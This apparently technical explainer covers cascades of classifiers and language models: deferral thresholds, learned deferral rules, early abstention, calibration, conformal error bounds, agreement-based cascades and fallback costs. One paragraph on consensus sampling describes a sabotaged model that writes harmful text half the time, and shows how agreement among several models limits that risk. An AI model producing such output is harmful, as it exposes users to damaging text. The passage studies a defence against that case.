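A threshold on p₁ works as well as the best rule if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank the inputs in the same order. The simplest case is a second model that is equally reliable on every input. For example, if p₂ is always 0.9 and c is 0.05, the best rule is to pass an input on when p₁ is below 0.85. If the second model never errs, the rule becomes Chow's, with c in place of d. A threshold also works as well as the best rule when the second model is less accurate on harder inputs, as long as p₂ depends only on p₁ and falls more slowly than p₁ does.

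Jitkrittum and colleagues showed three situations in which a threshold does worse. In the first, the second model is a specialist. They paired a small classifier trained on all of ImageNet with a larger one trained on every dog picture (119 categories) but only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was 100%, taking the second model's confidence into account barely improved the cascade. At 4% and 2% it clearly helped, because a plain threshold sent pictures of other things to a model trained mostly on dogs.

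The second situation is noisy labels. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's categories. Neither model could learn these categories. The first model's confidence on them was low, so the threshold passed their images on, and much of the second model's time went to images it couldn't classify either.

In the third situation, the mix of inputs changes after training. In one experiment, both networks were trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which 50 or 75 of the categories had only a tenth of the usual images, then tested on equal numbers of images from every category. The larger network did better on the rare categories, so the benefit of passing an image on depended on its category as well as on the first network's confidence.

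Language models can also have uneven strengths. *EpiArb* (2026) cites recent work on machine translation and rubric-based grading that found stronger models were not better on every item. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested cascades that started with the judge that was most accurate overall. For three types of hallucination, accuracy peaked when the cascade passed on the 20% to 30% of items this judge was least confident about, and eventually fell as more were passed on. For another type, the cascade was less accurate than the first judge alone at every share tested.

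### Rules trained to predict the benefit

One remedy is to train a small network to estimate p₂ − p₁ from the first model's output probabilities. The developer runs both models on labelled examples and gives each example a target of +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 otherwise. The average target for inputs of a given kind is p₂ − p₁, so the cascade can compare the network's prediction with c. Jitkrittum and colleagues also tried training the network to predict the difference between the two models' probabilities for the correct category, or the second model's highest probability. In the latter case, the rule subtracts the first model's highest probability from the network's prediction.

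Their network had two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, so it added very little computation, and the second model ran only on the inputs passed to it. In all three problem situations, the trained rules gave higher accuracy than a threshold over much of the range of deferral rates. For example, they learned not to pass on images that the second model was also likely to get wrong.

Such a rule adds little in the ordinary case where both models are good general classifiers. If the second model's probabilities are close to the truth, predicting its confidence means estimating the same probabilities the first model already estimates. If the second model's errors can't be predicted from the first model's output, the best estimate of its chance of error is a constant, and the rule reduces to a threshold on the first model's confidence.

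Even a network this small can overfit. When the specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and a trained rule did well on its training examples but failed on new ones. As with a learned rejector, a developer should keep a trained rule only if it beats the plain threshold on held-out examples.

### How many language models a cascade needs

Cascades became popular for language models because the models differ widely in price. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *FrugalGPT* that the fees of commercial models differed by up to a factor of a hundred. Their system learned which models to call, and in what order, for different queries. It matched the best single model, such as GPT-4, at up to 98% lower cost, or beat GPT-4's accuracy by 4% at the same cost.

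FrugalGPT's experiments used cascades of three models but did not compare them with the best possible pairs. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, May 2026) made this comparison with eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on five benchmarks. It used nine confidence scores, five based on token probabilities and four learned from labelled examples. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched for the models and thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on half of the questions, then tested them on the other half. The results were averaged over all budgets and 50 random splits, and the table shows their range across the nine scores, in percentage points.

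| Benchmark | Best pair compared with best single model | Effect of also allowing three models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.3 to +3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 |
| TriviaQA | +5.3 to +7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 |
| MATH | +2.1 to +3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +6.2 to +8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +4.7 to +7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 |

Two-model cascades helped on every benchmark with every score. Allowing three, four or five models didn't raise accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. The search could always have kept the best pair, so the losses came from longer cascades that did better on the first half of the questions but worse on the test questions. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the results, because when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, a third model still added at most 0.5 points at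 more than 99% of budgets on four of the five benchmarks.

These results are averages over budgets, so a longer cascade may still be best at a particular budget. Bouchard left out scores that need extra model calls, such as agreement between repeated samples.

Two of the learned scores predicted the benefit of passing a question on, the same target that Jitkrittum and colleagues used. One of them took as input an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question and the first model's answer. In pairs, it did 1.3 to 2.7 points better on four benchmarks than a score that used the same embedding to predict only whether the first model was right, and the two nearly tied on MMLU. It was the best of all nine scores on TriviaQA, MATH and LiveCodeBench. It also overfitted the most in longer cascades, losing 4.5 points on SimpleQA when the search could use five models. Predicting the benefit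 is therefore worth trying for a pair, but risky when the developer is also choosing among many sequences of models.

Savings vary just as widely between tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cascades matched the best language-model judge at less than half its cost on seven sets of graded material. On one of the seven, RiceChem, they did so at 5.6% of its cost. On a different set, ELLIPSE, the best cascade passed 98.5% of the comparisons to Gemini 3.1 Pro and did no better than Gemini alone.

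### Why an accurate confidence score may not help

Suppose a cascade's two models are tested on 100 questions. Both get the same 60 right, only the second model gets another 20 right, and both get the last 20 wrong. Two confidence scores each rank all 60 of the first model's right answers above all 40 of its wrong ones, so both have a perfect AUROC of 1. The first score ranks the 20 questions that both models get wrong lowest, while the second score ranks the 20 that only the second model gets right lowest. The table shows the cascade's accuracy, in per cent, as it passes more of the lowest-scoring questions to the second model.

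| Share passed on | Hopeless questions lowest | Recoverable questions lowest | Questions passed on at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 60 | 80 | 64 |
| 40% | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

At 20%, the first score is worse than passing questions on at random, even though it detects the first model's errors perfectly.

Bouchard derived an identity that measures this effect. For two models, the cascade's gain in accuracy over passing on the same share at random, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%, is

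a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's score for telling the first model's right answers from its wrong ones. A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for telling the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the example, the first term is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 for both scores. With the hopeless questions lowest, A₂ is 1, the second term is 0.08 and the average gain is 4 points. With the recoverable questions lowest, A₂ is 0.75, the second term is 0.04 and the gain is 8 points.

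The formula can be derived by giving each question a rank ρ, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The cascade passes a question on whenever the chosen share is above ρ, which is true for a fraction 1 − ρ of all possible shares. Random choice would pass it on half the time on average. The difference, ½ − ρ, is added to the cascade's advantage over random choice if only the second model is right and subtracted if only the first is. The average over all questions is the covariance between ρ and the first model's correctness minus the covariance between ρ and the second's. A model's right answers have an average rank that is A − ½ higher than that of its wrong ones, and multiplying this by a(1 − a) gives the covariance.

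Bouchard then tested the explanation with simulated scores whose AUROC for the current model's answer was always 0.9. When the scores depended only on whether the current model was right, allowing a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four benchmarks and nothing on LiveCodeBench. Bouchard next made the scores depend as much as possible, at the same AUROC, on how many of the other models got the question wrong, and the gains on those four benchmarks disappeared. On MATH, the first score's AUROC for the later answer rose from 0.67 to 0.93, and passing questions on by score became 1.1 points worse, on average, than passing them on at random.

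Real scores on MATH came close to this. The lowest token probability in an answer had an AUROC of 0.685 for the first model and 0.676 for the second, which made it only about 0.3 points better than random choice. Pairs that used this score still beat the best single model by 2.3 points. Much of that gain probably came from combining a cheap model with an expensive one to use a budget between their prices, which random choice would also allow.

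Some newer methods decide while the first model is still writing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) estimates whether the first model will succeed and uses that estimate to decide when to hand over to a stronger one. This can save part of the first model's computation, but the estimate doesn't indicate whether the stronger model would succeed.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, earlier wrote a cascade's error rate in terms of the same two covariances. On the hardest MATH questions, they compared the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model alone with cascades that ran a cheaper model before it. If waiting cost nothing, the large model alone was generally better once an error cost more than $0.10. If waiting cost $10 a minute, the cascades were generally better until an error cost about $1,000.

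The exception was a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B. This cascade remained the better choice in most cases even when an error cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but much better at judging its own answers. It also graded all the answers in the study. Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge this could have inflated its apparent skill, although they think the effect was small because the grader had the reference answers.

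### Abstaining before the last model

A score that identifies questions every model would get wrong works well for deciding when to abstain but poorly for deciding when to pass a question on. In the example with 100 questions, a cascade that uses the first score can abstain on the 20 lowest-scoring questions, pass the next 20 to the second model and answer the other 60 with the first. It makes no errors and runs the second model only 20 times.

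*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) adds this third choice to each stage by using two confidence thresholds. A model answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, passes the query on if its confidence is between the two, and makes the whole cascade abstain if its confidence is below the lower one. The last model has only the lower threshold.

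Abstaining early saves c, the cost of running the second model, when that model would have abstained anyway. If the second model can abstain too, passing an input on has an expected cost of c plus the smaller of 1 − p₂ and d. For input C in the first table, that is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, compared with 0.30 for abstaining at once.

Zellinger and colleagues estimated the possible saving as follows. Suppose the large model would abstain on 30% of queries. The small model's confidence identifies 20% of these in advance, and 80% of its early abstentions are on queries that the large model would also have declined. The early abstentions then consist of

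- 30% × 20% = 6% of all queries, on which the large model would have abstained, and
- a quarter as many again, or 1.5% of all queries, on which it would have answered.

Each early abstention costs about a tenth as much as running the query through the whole cascade. If C is the original cost per query, the new cost is 0.925C + 0.075 × C/10 = 0.9325C, a saving of 6.75%. The abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

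This calculation assumes that every query would otherwise reach the large model. If the small model answered half of the queries itself, the original average cost would be 0.55C. The same early abstentions would save 0.0675C, or about 12% of that cost.

Zellinger and colleagues tested 16 pairs of Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen models, comparing cascades with early abstention to cascades in which only the last model could abstain. For each of many combinations of weights on computation and abstention, they chose thresholds on about 300 examples and measured the results on about 1,000 others. The loss in the last column is the sum of errors, computation and abstentions under these weights.

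| Benchmark | Change in error rate | Change in cost | Change in abstention rate (points) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −6.8% | −4.1% | +3.7 | −1.2% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | −1.6% | −11.1% | +2.2 | −1.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | −3.2% | −15.2% | +3.0 | −3.2% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −1.4% | −7.5% | +2.0 | +2.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −2.4% | −19.7% | +2.5 | −1.7% |
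| XSum (summaries) | −14.6% | −20.3% | +11.0 | −7.3% |
| Average | −5.0% | −13.0% | +4.1 | −2.2% |

The lower cost is the main benefit. The average error rate fell only from 13.7% to 13.0%, while the abstention rate rose by 4.1 percentage points. If both rates are shares of all queries, as they are in the loss, that is about six more abstentions for each error removed. The gains were largest where computation was expensive and the penalty for abstaining was low.

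Early abstention raised the loss on TriviaQA, where the extra abstentions added more to the loss than the savings removed. The increase was 17% for GPT-4o mini followed by GPT-4o on that benchmark, and 12% for one pair of Qwen models on GSM8K. With ideal thresholds the loss could not rise, because a cascade can always set the first model's lower threshold to zero. The likely cause is that 300 examples were too few to choose the additional threshold well. A developer with little labelled data should check that early abstention lowers the loss on separate examples before using it.

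A cascade that uses one score for both decisions must also abstain on the inputs with the lowest confidence. If the recoverable questions in the earlier example had the lowest scores, early abstention would discard the questions that the second model could answer. The cascade in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) avoids this restriction by passing a query to the larger model when confidence is low and abstaining when a separate measure of uncertainty is high.

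### Replacing a model in the cascade

A rule trained to predict p₂ − p₁ fits one pair of models, so a developer who replaces either model has to retrain the rule. A threshold on raw confidence has a similar problem, because a score of 0.9 may mean 95% accuracy for one model and 75% for another. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes calibrating each model separately with its own temperature, then using the same threshold for all of them. The calibration is meant to give the threshold the same meaning for every model, although calibration seldom improves the ranking of a model's answers.

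Their default threshold is the large model's accuracy on the calibration set. If the large model is right 80% of the time, a smaller model answers whenever its calibrated confidence is at least 80%. This threshold doesn't depend on which small model comes first, so a developer can replace that model, fit one new temperature and keep the threshold. In tests on ImageNet, four very different classifiers had nearly the same relationship between confidence and accuracy after calibration.

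Reusing the threshold is safe if the new model is well calibrated and the large model's chance of being right doesn't vary much with the small model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that, compared with the best rule based on the small model's confidence, reusing the threshold adds at most the average calibration error plus the average variation in the loss from passing an input on. The second condition is essentially the one that Jitkrittum and colleagues identified for plain thresholds.

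The large model usually does worse on inputs that are hard for the small one, so its overall accuracy tends to be too high a threshold for the small model's confidence. Suppose the large model is right on 90% of all inputs but on only 80% of those where the small model's confidence is 85%. The shared threshold of 90% passes these inputs on, although the small model would have been right more often.

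Zhang and colleagues also use the small model's answer after passing an input on to the large model. They look at the calibration examples on which the small model is more confident than the large one. If using the small model's answers there would correct more errors than it would introduce, the cascade combines the two models' outputs instead of discarding the small model's. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, a cascade of Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 4 26B averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for Gemma alone. A cascade that used a threshold on the margin between the small model's two best answers, and did not combine outputs, reached 69.7% at a similar cost.

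The new cascade avoided about 47% of the calls to Gemma but reduced total compute by only 16%, where the compute for each run is measured by the model's number of parameters. The reduction was smaller because Ministral runs on every question and has nearly a third as many parameters as Gemma.

In another test, longer cascades saved much more computation than Bouchard's results might suggest. Zhang and colleagues put increasing numbers of image classifiers in front of a large one, Swin-V2-L. Going from two models to four cut computation by 39%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.2% to 86.1%. Adding a fifth, sixth and seventh model increased computation again. But the two-model cascade always began with the very small MnasNet, whereas Bouchard compared longer cascades with the best pair available. A better first model might have achieved part of the same saving with only two models.

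Setting up the calibrated cascade took 12 seconds, versus 3,777 seconds for FrugalGPT and 156 to 4,891 seconds for five systems that train a router to choose a model in advance. These times exclude running the models on the labelled examples, which a developer still has to do for any new model. The table shows what the developer can keep after a change.

| What changes | What the developer can keep | What the developer has to redo |
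|---|---|---|
| Small model | Threshold, large model's temperature | Small model's temperature, check on combining outputs |
| Large model | Small model's temperature | Large model's temperature, threshold, check on combining outputs |
| Computing budget | Temperatures | Threshold, if the developer chose it for a budget |
| Source of inputs | Nothing without new tests | Temperatures, threshold, check on combining outputs |

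A statistical guarantee on the error rate does not carry over in any of these cases, even when the threshold stays the same.

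## Whether a cascade makes fewer errors than its members

The joint error of a cascade with K stages is a sum,

J = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K,

where e_k is the share of all inputs that reach stage k and get a wrong answer there. Each input gets at most one answer, so the terms don't overlap. None of them can be negative, so a cascade never makes fewer errors than its first stage would make alone with the same threshold.

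It can make fewer errors than its last model would make alone, because the earlier stages take over some of that model's inputs. With two stages, the joint error equals

- the second model's joint error when it runs alone,
- plus the first model's errors on the inputs that the first model answers,
- minus the errors that the second model would have made on those same inputs.

The cascade makes fewer errors than the second model alone only if the second model would make more errors than the first on the inputs the first model answers. That depends on how much the two models struggle with the same inputs. Suppose the first model answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 16 wrong, while the second model, running alone, answers all 1,000 and gets 50 wrong. The cascade then makes fewer errors only if more than 16 of those 50 errors are on the 800 inputs the first model answers.

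| Where the second model's 50 errors fall | Errors on the 200 inputs it receives | Errors of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all inputs | 10 | 26 |
| Half of them on the 200 | 25 | 41 |
| All of them on the 200 | 50 | 66 |

The same two models can thus give a cascade with about half as many errors as the second model, or a third more. The break-even point is 34 of the 50 errors. A developer can't tell which case applies from the models' separate accuracy figures, and so has to run the models on the same labelled examples.

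### From the most cautious model to the least

Mohamadi and colleagues tested a cascade of this kind with the language models they had trained under different penalties λ for wrong answers. The model trained with the highest penalty answers first, and a question passes to the next model whenever one replies "I don't know". The table splits their results on MATH by stage. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all problems, and the last two give the percentage of a model's answers that were wrong.

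| Stage | Received | Right | Wrong | Wrong among its answers | The same, running alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 100 | 62.85 | 2.75 | 4 | 4 |
| λ = 5 | 34.39 | 19.77 | 2.62 | 12 | 6 |
| λ = 2 | 12.01 | 4.07 | 0.86 | 17 | 7 |
| λ = 1 | 7.08 | 1.85 | 0.63 | 25 | 7 |
| λ = 0 | 4.60 | 1.43 | 3.10 | 68 | 11 |

Every model after the first was much less reliable in the cascade than alone, because it received only the problems that more cautious models had declined. The λ = 0 model, which almost never abstains, got 11% of its answers wrong when run alone and 68% wrong as the fifth stage. Adding it raised the share of right answers from 88.54% to 89.97% and the share of wrong ones from 6.86% to 9.96%. The fifth stage is therefore worth adding only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

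The cascades do not consistently make fewer errors than their own members. All figures except the average number of queries are again percentages of all problems.

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 model alone | 87.61 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 1 |
| First four stages | 88.54 | 6.86 | 4.60 | 1.53 |
| λ = 0 model alone | 88.48 | 11.44 | 0.08 | 1 |
| All five stages | 89.97 | 9.96 | 0.07 | 1.58 |
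| Majority of 4 answers, λ = 0 | 90.20 | 9.73 | 0.07 | 4 |
| Majority of 16 answers, λ = 0 | 91.05 | 8.87 | 0.08 | 16 |

The full cascade made 13% fewer errors than its last model alone. The four-stage cascade made more errors than its last model, the λ = 1 model, but also gave slightly more right answers. If each error cancels one right answer, the four-stage cascade scores 81.7 points per 100 problems and the λ = 1 model scores 81.4. If each error cancels five, the cascade scores 54.2 and the λ = 1 model scores 56.4. The three more cautious models in front of the λ = 1 model therefore contributed almost nothing, probably because all of them derive from the same 4-billion-parameter model and tend to fail on the same problems. They also take at least as much computation to run as the models behind them, so this cascade uses extra queries, whereas most cascades save computation.

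Majority voting over 16 answers was the most accurate system that Mohamadi and colleagues tested on MATH, but it used about ten times as many queries as the full cascade. Voting over four answers was only slightly more accurate than the cascade and used two and a half times as many queries. All the error rates are a little too high because 10% to 21% of the answers the grading program marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation.

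On the puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, the five-stage cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong, with 2.2 queries on average. The λ = 0 model alone got about 85% right.

### Asking the same model again

A cascade can also consist of one model queried repeatedly. A language model's output is partly random, so a model that abstains once may answer on the next attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 model the same question until it answered or reached a limit on attempts. With up to 16 attempts per question on MATH, it got 90.30% right, and so at most 9.70% wrong, using 1.43 queries on average. It gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the cascade of five models, and used fewer queries.

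The gain was larger on the puzzles. With up to 64 attempts, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Wrong or unreadable answers rose from 3% to 7%. About one in five of the answers gained by asking again was wrong, compared with about one in 27 on the first attempt.

Repetition can undo the caution that training put in. Suppose that on each attempt at some question the model answers rightly with probability a, answers wrongly with probability b and abstains with probability c. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a wrong answer within B attempts is

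b(1 − c^B)/(1 − c).

A model might abstain on a particular question 90% of the time, answer correctly 4% of the time and answer wrongly 6% of the time. If a system retries whenever the model abstains, the chance of a wrong answer rises to 49% with up to sixteen attempts and approaches 60% with unlimited attempts. The error rate on single attempts is therefore a poor guide to the error rate of a system that retries, and the operator has to measure the whole loop. The same applies when a user presses "regenerate" after a refusal.

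### A guarantee for the joint error

If each term in the error sum has a known limit, the cascade's total error does too. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) gets these limits from split conformal prediction, which gives each stage a set of possible answers that omits the right one on at most a chosen share α of inputs. A stage answers if its set contains exactly one option and otherwise passes the question on.

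The method doesn't need token probabilities. Each model answers a multiple-choice question 16 times, and an option's score is 1 minus the share of samples that chose it. If a model answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, the scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a calibrated threshold of 0.5, only A is in the set, so the stage answers "A". With a threshold of 0.8, the set contains A and B, so the stage passes the question to the next one.

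Dou and colleagues' example reverses the relationship between α and the threshold by pairing the threshold of 0.5 with a small α. A smaller α makes the threshold a higher calibration score. The sets then grow, fewer of them contain a single option, and the cascade passes on more questions, as expected from a stricter limit on errors. The proofs in their appendix use the correct direction.

The guarantee states that wrong answers accepted in this way make up at most Kα of all inputs, for K stages. The proof takes three steps:

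1. Suppose stage k is the first to have a single-option set, and its answer is wrong. Its set then omits the right answer.
2. Stage k's set omits the right answer on at most a share α of all inputs, counting those that never reach it. The share that reach it and get a wrong answer can't be larger, so e_k ≤ α.
3. Adding the K terms gives a joint error of at most Kα.

With two stages and α = 5%, the limit is 10%. A developer who wants 5% overall can calibrate each stage at 2.5%, or divide the 5% unevenly, such as 4% for the first stage and 1% for the second. Because of step 2, the developer can calibrate every stage on ordinary inputs, even though the later stages receive unusually hard ones. As with split conformal prediction, the limit holds only on average over calibration sets.

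The result limits joint error but not selective risk, which can be much higher when coverage is low. Dou and colleagues also give a version that keeps selective risk below α, but it assumes that each stage's sets are as reliable on the questions where the cascade stops as on all questions. A similar assumption failed badly on MATH, where the λ = 5 model's error rate doubled when it received only the questions another model had declined.

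The limit has a larger gap at the end of the cascade. If the last stage's set doesn't contain exactly one option, the published algorithm still returns the most frequent answer, and the limit doesn't cover these forced answers. Dou and colleagues call them rare in practice, but they seem to have been common in their own results for the Llama models on GPQA Diamond. At α = 10%, every final set included the right answer, so any answer from a single-option set was right. But the cascade's accuracy was at most 35.3%, so the errors, on at least 64.7% of the questions, must all have been forced answers. If the cascade abstained at this point instead, the limit would cover every answer it gave, but most of these questions would go to the fallback.

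Across four model families and 18 benchmarks, at most 13.8% of final sets omitted the right answer at α = 10%, well below the guaranteed maximum of 20%. This share includes the large sets behind forced answers, which rarely omit the right answer, so it doesn't estimate how often the cascade was wrong.

Dou and colleagues also report higher accuracy than simpler cascades in 49 of 72 comparisons, but they used the test questions to choose the best settings for both their cascade and the simpler ones. Some of the differences are hard to explain. The most frequent option always has the lowest score, so it is in every set that isn't empty. The cascade should therefore give the same answers as a majority vote of the large model when the first stage passes everything on, apart from ties. But on one exam benchmark the reported accuracies were 45.7% and 51.0% on the same samples. These problems with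 the experiments don't affect the proof.

### Cascades with a limit on selective risk

A cascade's selective risk is a weighted average of its stages' selective risks, so if each stage's risk is at most α, the cascade's is too, however many stages there are. Each stage's risk has to be measured on the inputs that reach that stage. But the chances that each limit fails can add up. With three stages and a 10% chance of failure at each, the chance that at least one threshold is too permissive may be as high as 30%.

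In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) apply such limits to language models that judge which of two responses people would prefer. An answer counts as right if it matches the human preference. To get a confidence score, they show the judge a few example preferences from each of several annotators in turn and average the resulting probabilities. They set the thresholds with the binomial bound, testing from the strictest down and stopping at the first failure.

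On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, they aimed for 80% agreement with people and a 90% chance of reaching it:

| Judges | Agreement among answers | Coverage | Cost compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, always answering | 77.8% | 100% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.215 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.126 |

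Both cascades reached the target in just over 90% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The weakest cascade, in the third row, contains no model as strong as GPT-4, but its answers were more reliable than GPT-4's because it declined nearly a third of the comparisons. It agreed with people on 55% of all comparisons and disagreed on 13%, while GPT-4 agreed on 78% and disagreed on 22%.

Calibration was essential. On a set of summaries with a 90% target, a cascade with thresholds set as if the models' confidence were accurate reached the target in none of the 1,000 splits. The calibrated cascade reached it in 90.8% of them, with 55.7% coverage. People disagreed with one another more on the conversations that the judges declined than on those they answered, so many of the declined comparisons were probably ambiguous.

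*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to judges that pick the best of up to 20 responses. Conformal prediction first reduces the candidates to a shortlist that contains the preferred response with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks a response only if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, which limits the error rate to ε when the shortlist contains the preferred response. With α and ε both at 10%, the target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement. Multiplying the two requires that the shortlist misses the preferred response no more often when the judge is confident than when it isn't. Li and colleagues support this with measurements but don't prove it.

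Li and colleagues support the guarantee for whole cascades with experiments on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B. With ten candidates, the cascade of all three covered 81% of inputs and reached the target in 94.2% of splits, while GPT-OSS-120B alone covered 70% and reached it in 96.8%. They write that the strongest model, GPT-OSS-120B, runs on fewer than 30% of inputs, but that figure is its share of the cascade's answers. It also runs on every input the cascade declines, so it ran on about 42% of all inputs.

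Their comparison with the older method deserves caution. They report that one judge without the shortlist averaged 74% agreement on Chatbot Arena, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, but reached 81% in 47.6% of splits. With that average and spread, at most about 13% of splits could have reached 81%. They also attribute the older method's failures to confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement, but such scores should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. A procedure that stops at its first failure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in its list passes the test, which has a probability of at most δ for any score.

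### Requiring models to agree

In all these cascades, one confident model is enough for an answer, as in the rule that Jitkrittum and colleagues analysed. The opposite rule runs several models on every input and abstains unless they all give the same answer. A wrong answer then requires every model to be wrong, so the combination can't make more errors than the member that makes the fewest. Adding a model can only remove answers, unlike adding a stage to a cascade, which can only add them. The drawbacks are that every model has to run on every input and that an answer is blocked if even one member abstains.

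How much agreement helps depends on shared errors. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong:

| Errors | Coverage | Joint error | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half of them shared by all three | 86% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| All shared | 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the models share half their errors, the joint error is fifty times as large as it would be if their errors were independent. Coverage also rises, so an operator who sees the models agree more often might think the system has improved.

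Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024) combine the two rules in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*. Each stage except possibly the last is a group of models of similar size. The group answers if enough of its members agree, and otherwise the input goes to larger models. Kolawole and colleagues call a deferral rule safe if the first stage's joint error is at most some small ε, and they prove that a two-stage cascade then has an error rate at most ε higher than the large model alone. This follows from the error sum, since the first term is at most ε and the second can't exceed the large model's total error rate. They choose the required level of agreement using a small held-out sample, so ε is an estimate and not a guaranteed limit.

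In most of their experiments on images and text, the cascades were at least as accurate as the best single model, and often one or two percentage points better. The extra models needn't cost much. In one test, the first stage used three language models with a combined price of $0.58 per million tokens, and the last stage used Llama 3.1 405B, at $5. If the models within a stage can't run in parallel and are nearly as large as the next one, the cascade may cost more than it saves. Because the last stage always answers, these cascades preserve the large model's accuracy but don't make it more reliable on hard inputs.

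Long texts need a different test of agreement, because two models rarely write the same paragraph. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use the probabilities that the models assign to a response. Their algorithm draws a response y from one of k models, chosen at random, and returns it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

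Otherwise it draws again, and it abstains after R failed rounds. The chance of drawing y in a round is the denominator, so the chance of drawing and returning it is the numerator, which is the average of the s lowest values. That average is no greater than the average over any s models, including the safest s. In each round, the chance of returning an unsafe response is therefore at most the average risk of the safest s models, even if nobody knows which ones they are. Over R rounds, it is at most R times that average risk.

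For example, take three models and s = 2. One model has been sabotaged and produces harmful text half the time, while the others do so once in a thousand responses. Over ten rounds, the chance of returning a harmful response is at most 1%. The algorithm never returns text that only the sabotaged model would write, because the numerator for that text is zero. The method fails if too few of the models are safe, and it abstains often if the safe ones rarely assign probability to the same responses. The upper bound on the chance of a harmful response also grows with each round, much as errors accumulate when a system repeatedly queries one model.

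### When one model's output feeds the next

The models in a cascade all attempt the same question, whereas *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) studies models that each solve a part of it. A teacher breaks a complicated yes-or-no concept into simpler ones and teaches them one at a time. Each new concept is a simple combination of the input's features and the concepts already learned, so later parts use the outputs of earlier ones.

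Errors accumulate when ordinary classifiers are combined in a cascade. If a task has 100 parts and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, at least one part is wrong on 63% of inputs, and nothing in its output marks the error for later parts. Rivest and Sloan's learner instead answers each part only when all the candidate rules that fit its examples agree, as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's later perfect learning. The finished program either gives the right answer or replies "I don't know". With high probability over the training examples, it rarely abstains.

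Abstentions still accumulate along the chain, but visibly. If each of the 100 parts abstains on at most 0.01% of inputs, then at most 1% of inputs make any part abstain. Some abstentions do no harm, since "A or B" is true whenever A is, even if B is unknown. The guarantee that no answer is wrong holds only if the examples contain no errors and every part's candidate rules include a true one. Language models meet neither condition, so a chain built from them can still pass on confident mistakes. The chance that the final answer is wrong is then at most the sum of each part's chance of being the first to make a mistake.

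## What the system does when no model answers

Every cascade that can abstain needs a fallback. A self-driving car at a junction still has to stop or go, and a patient can't wait for a better model. A bad fallback can do more harm than the errors that abstaining prevents.

A safe fallback has to take effect before the deadline, even though the models have already used some of the time. It has to work without the part that failed, so a car needs a way to stop without its cameras if they fail. It has to do less harm than the error it prevents. It also has to keep up with the models' abstentions, even on days when there are far more than usual.

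### How the fallback's cost changes the threshold

Chow's rule puts the threshold at 1 − d, where d is the cost of abstaining as a share of the cost of an error. In practice d has two parts: the cost f of using the fallback, such as a reviewer's time, and the chance e that the fallback also gets the input wrong. The model should therefore answer when

p ≥ 1 − f − e.

Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a reviewer costs $20 per case.

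| Reviewer | f | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.02 | 0 | 98% |
| Wrong on 5% of declined cases | 0.02 | 0.05 | 93% |
| Wrong on 30% of declined cases | 0.02 | 0.30 | 68% |
| Wrong on 30%, and the delay costs $150 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 53% |

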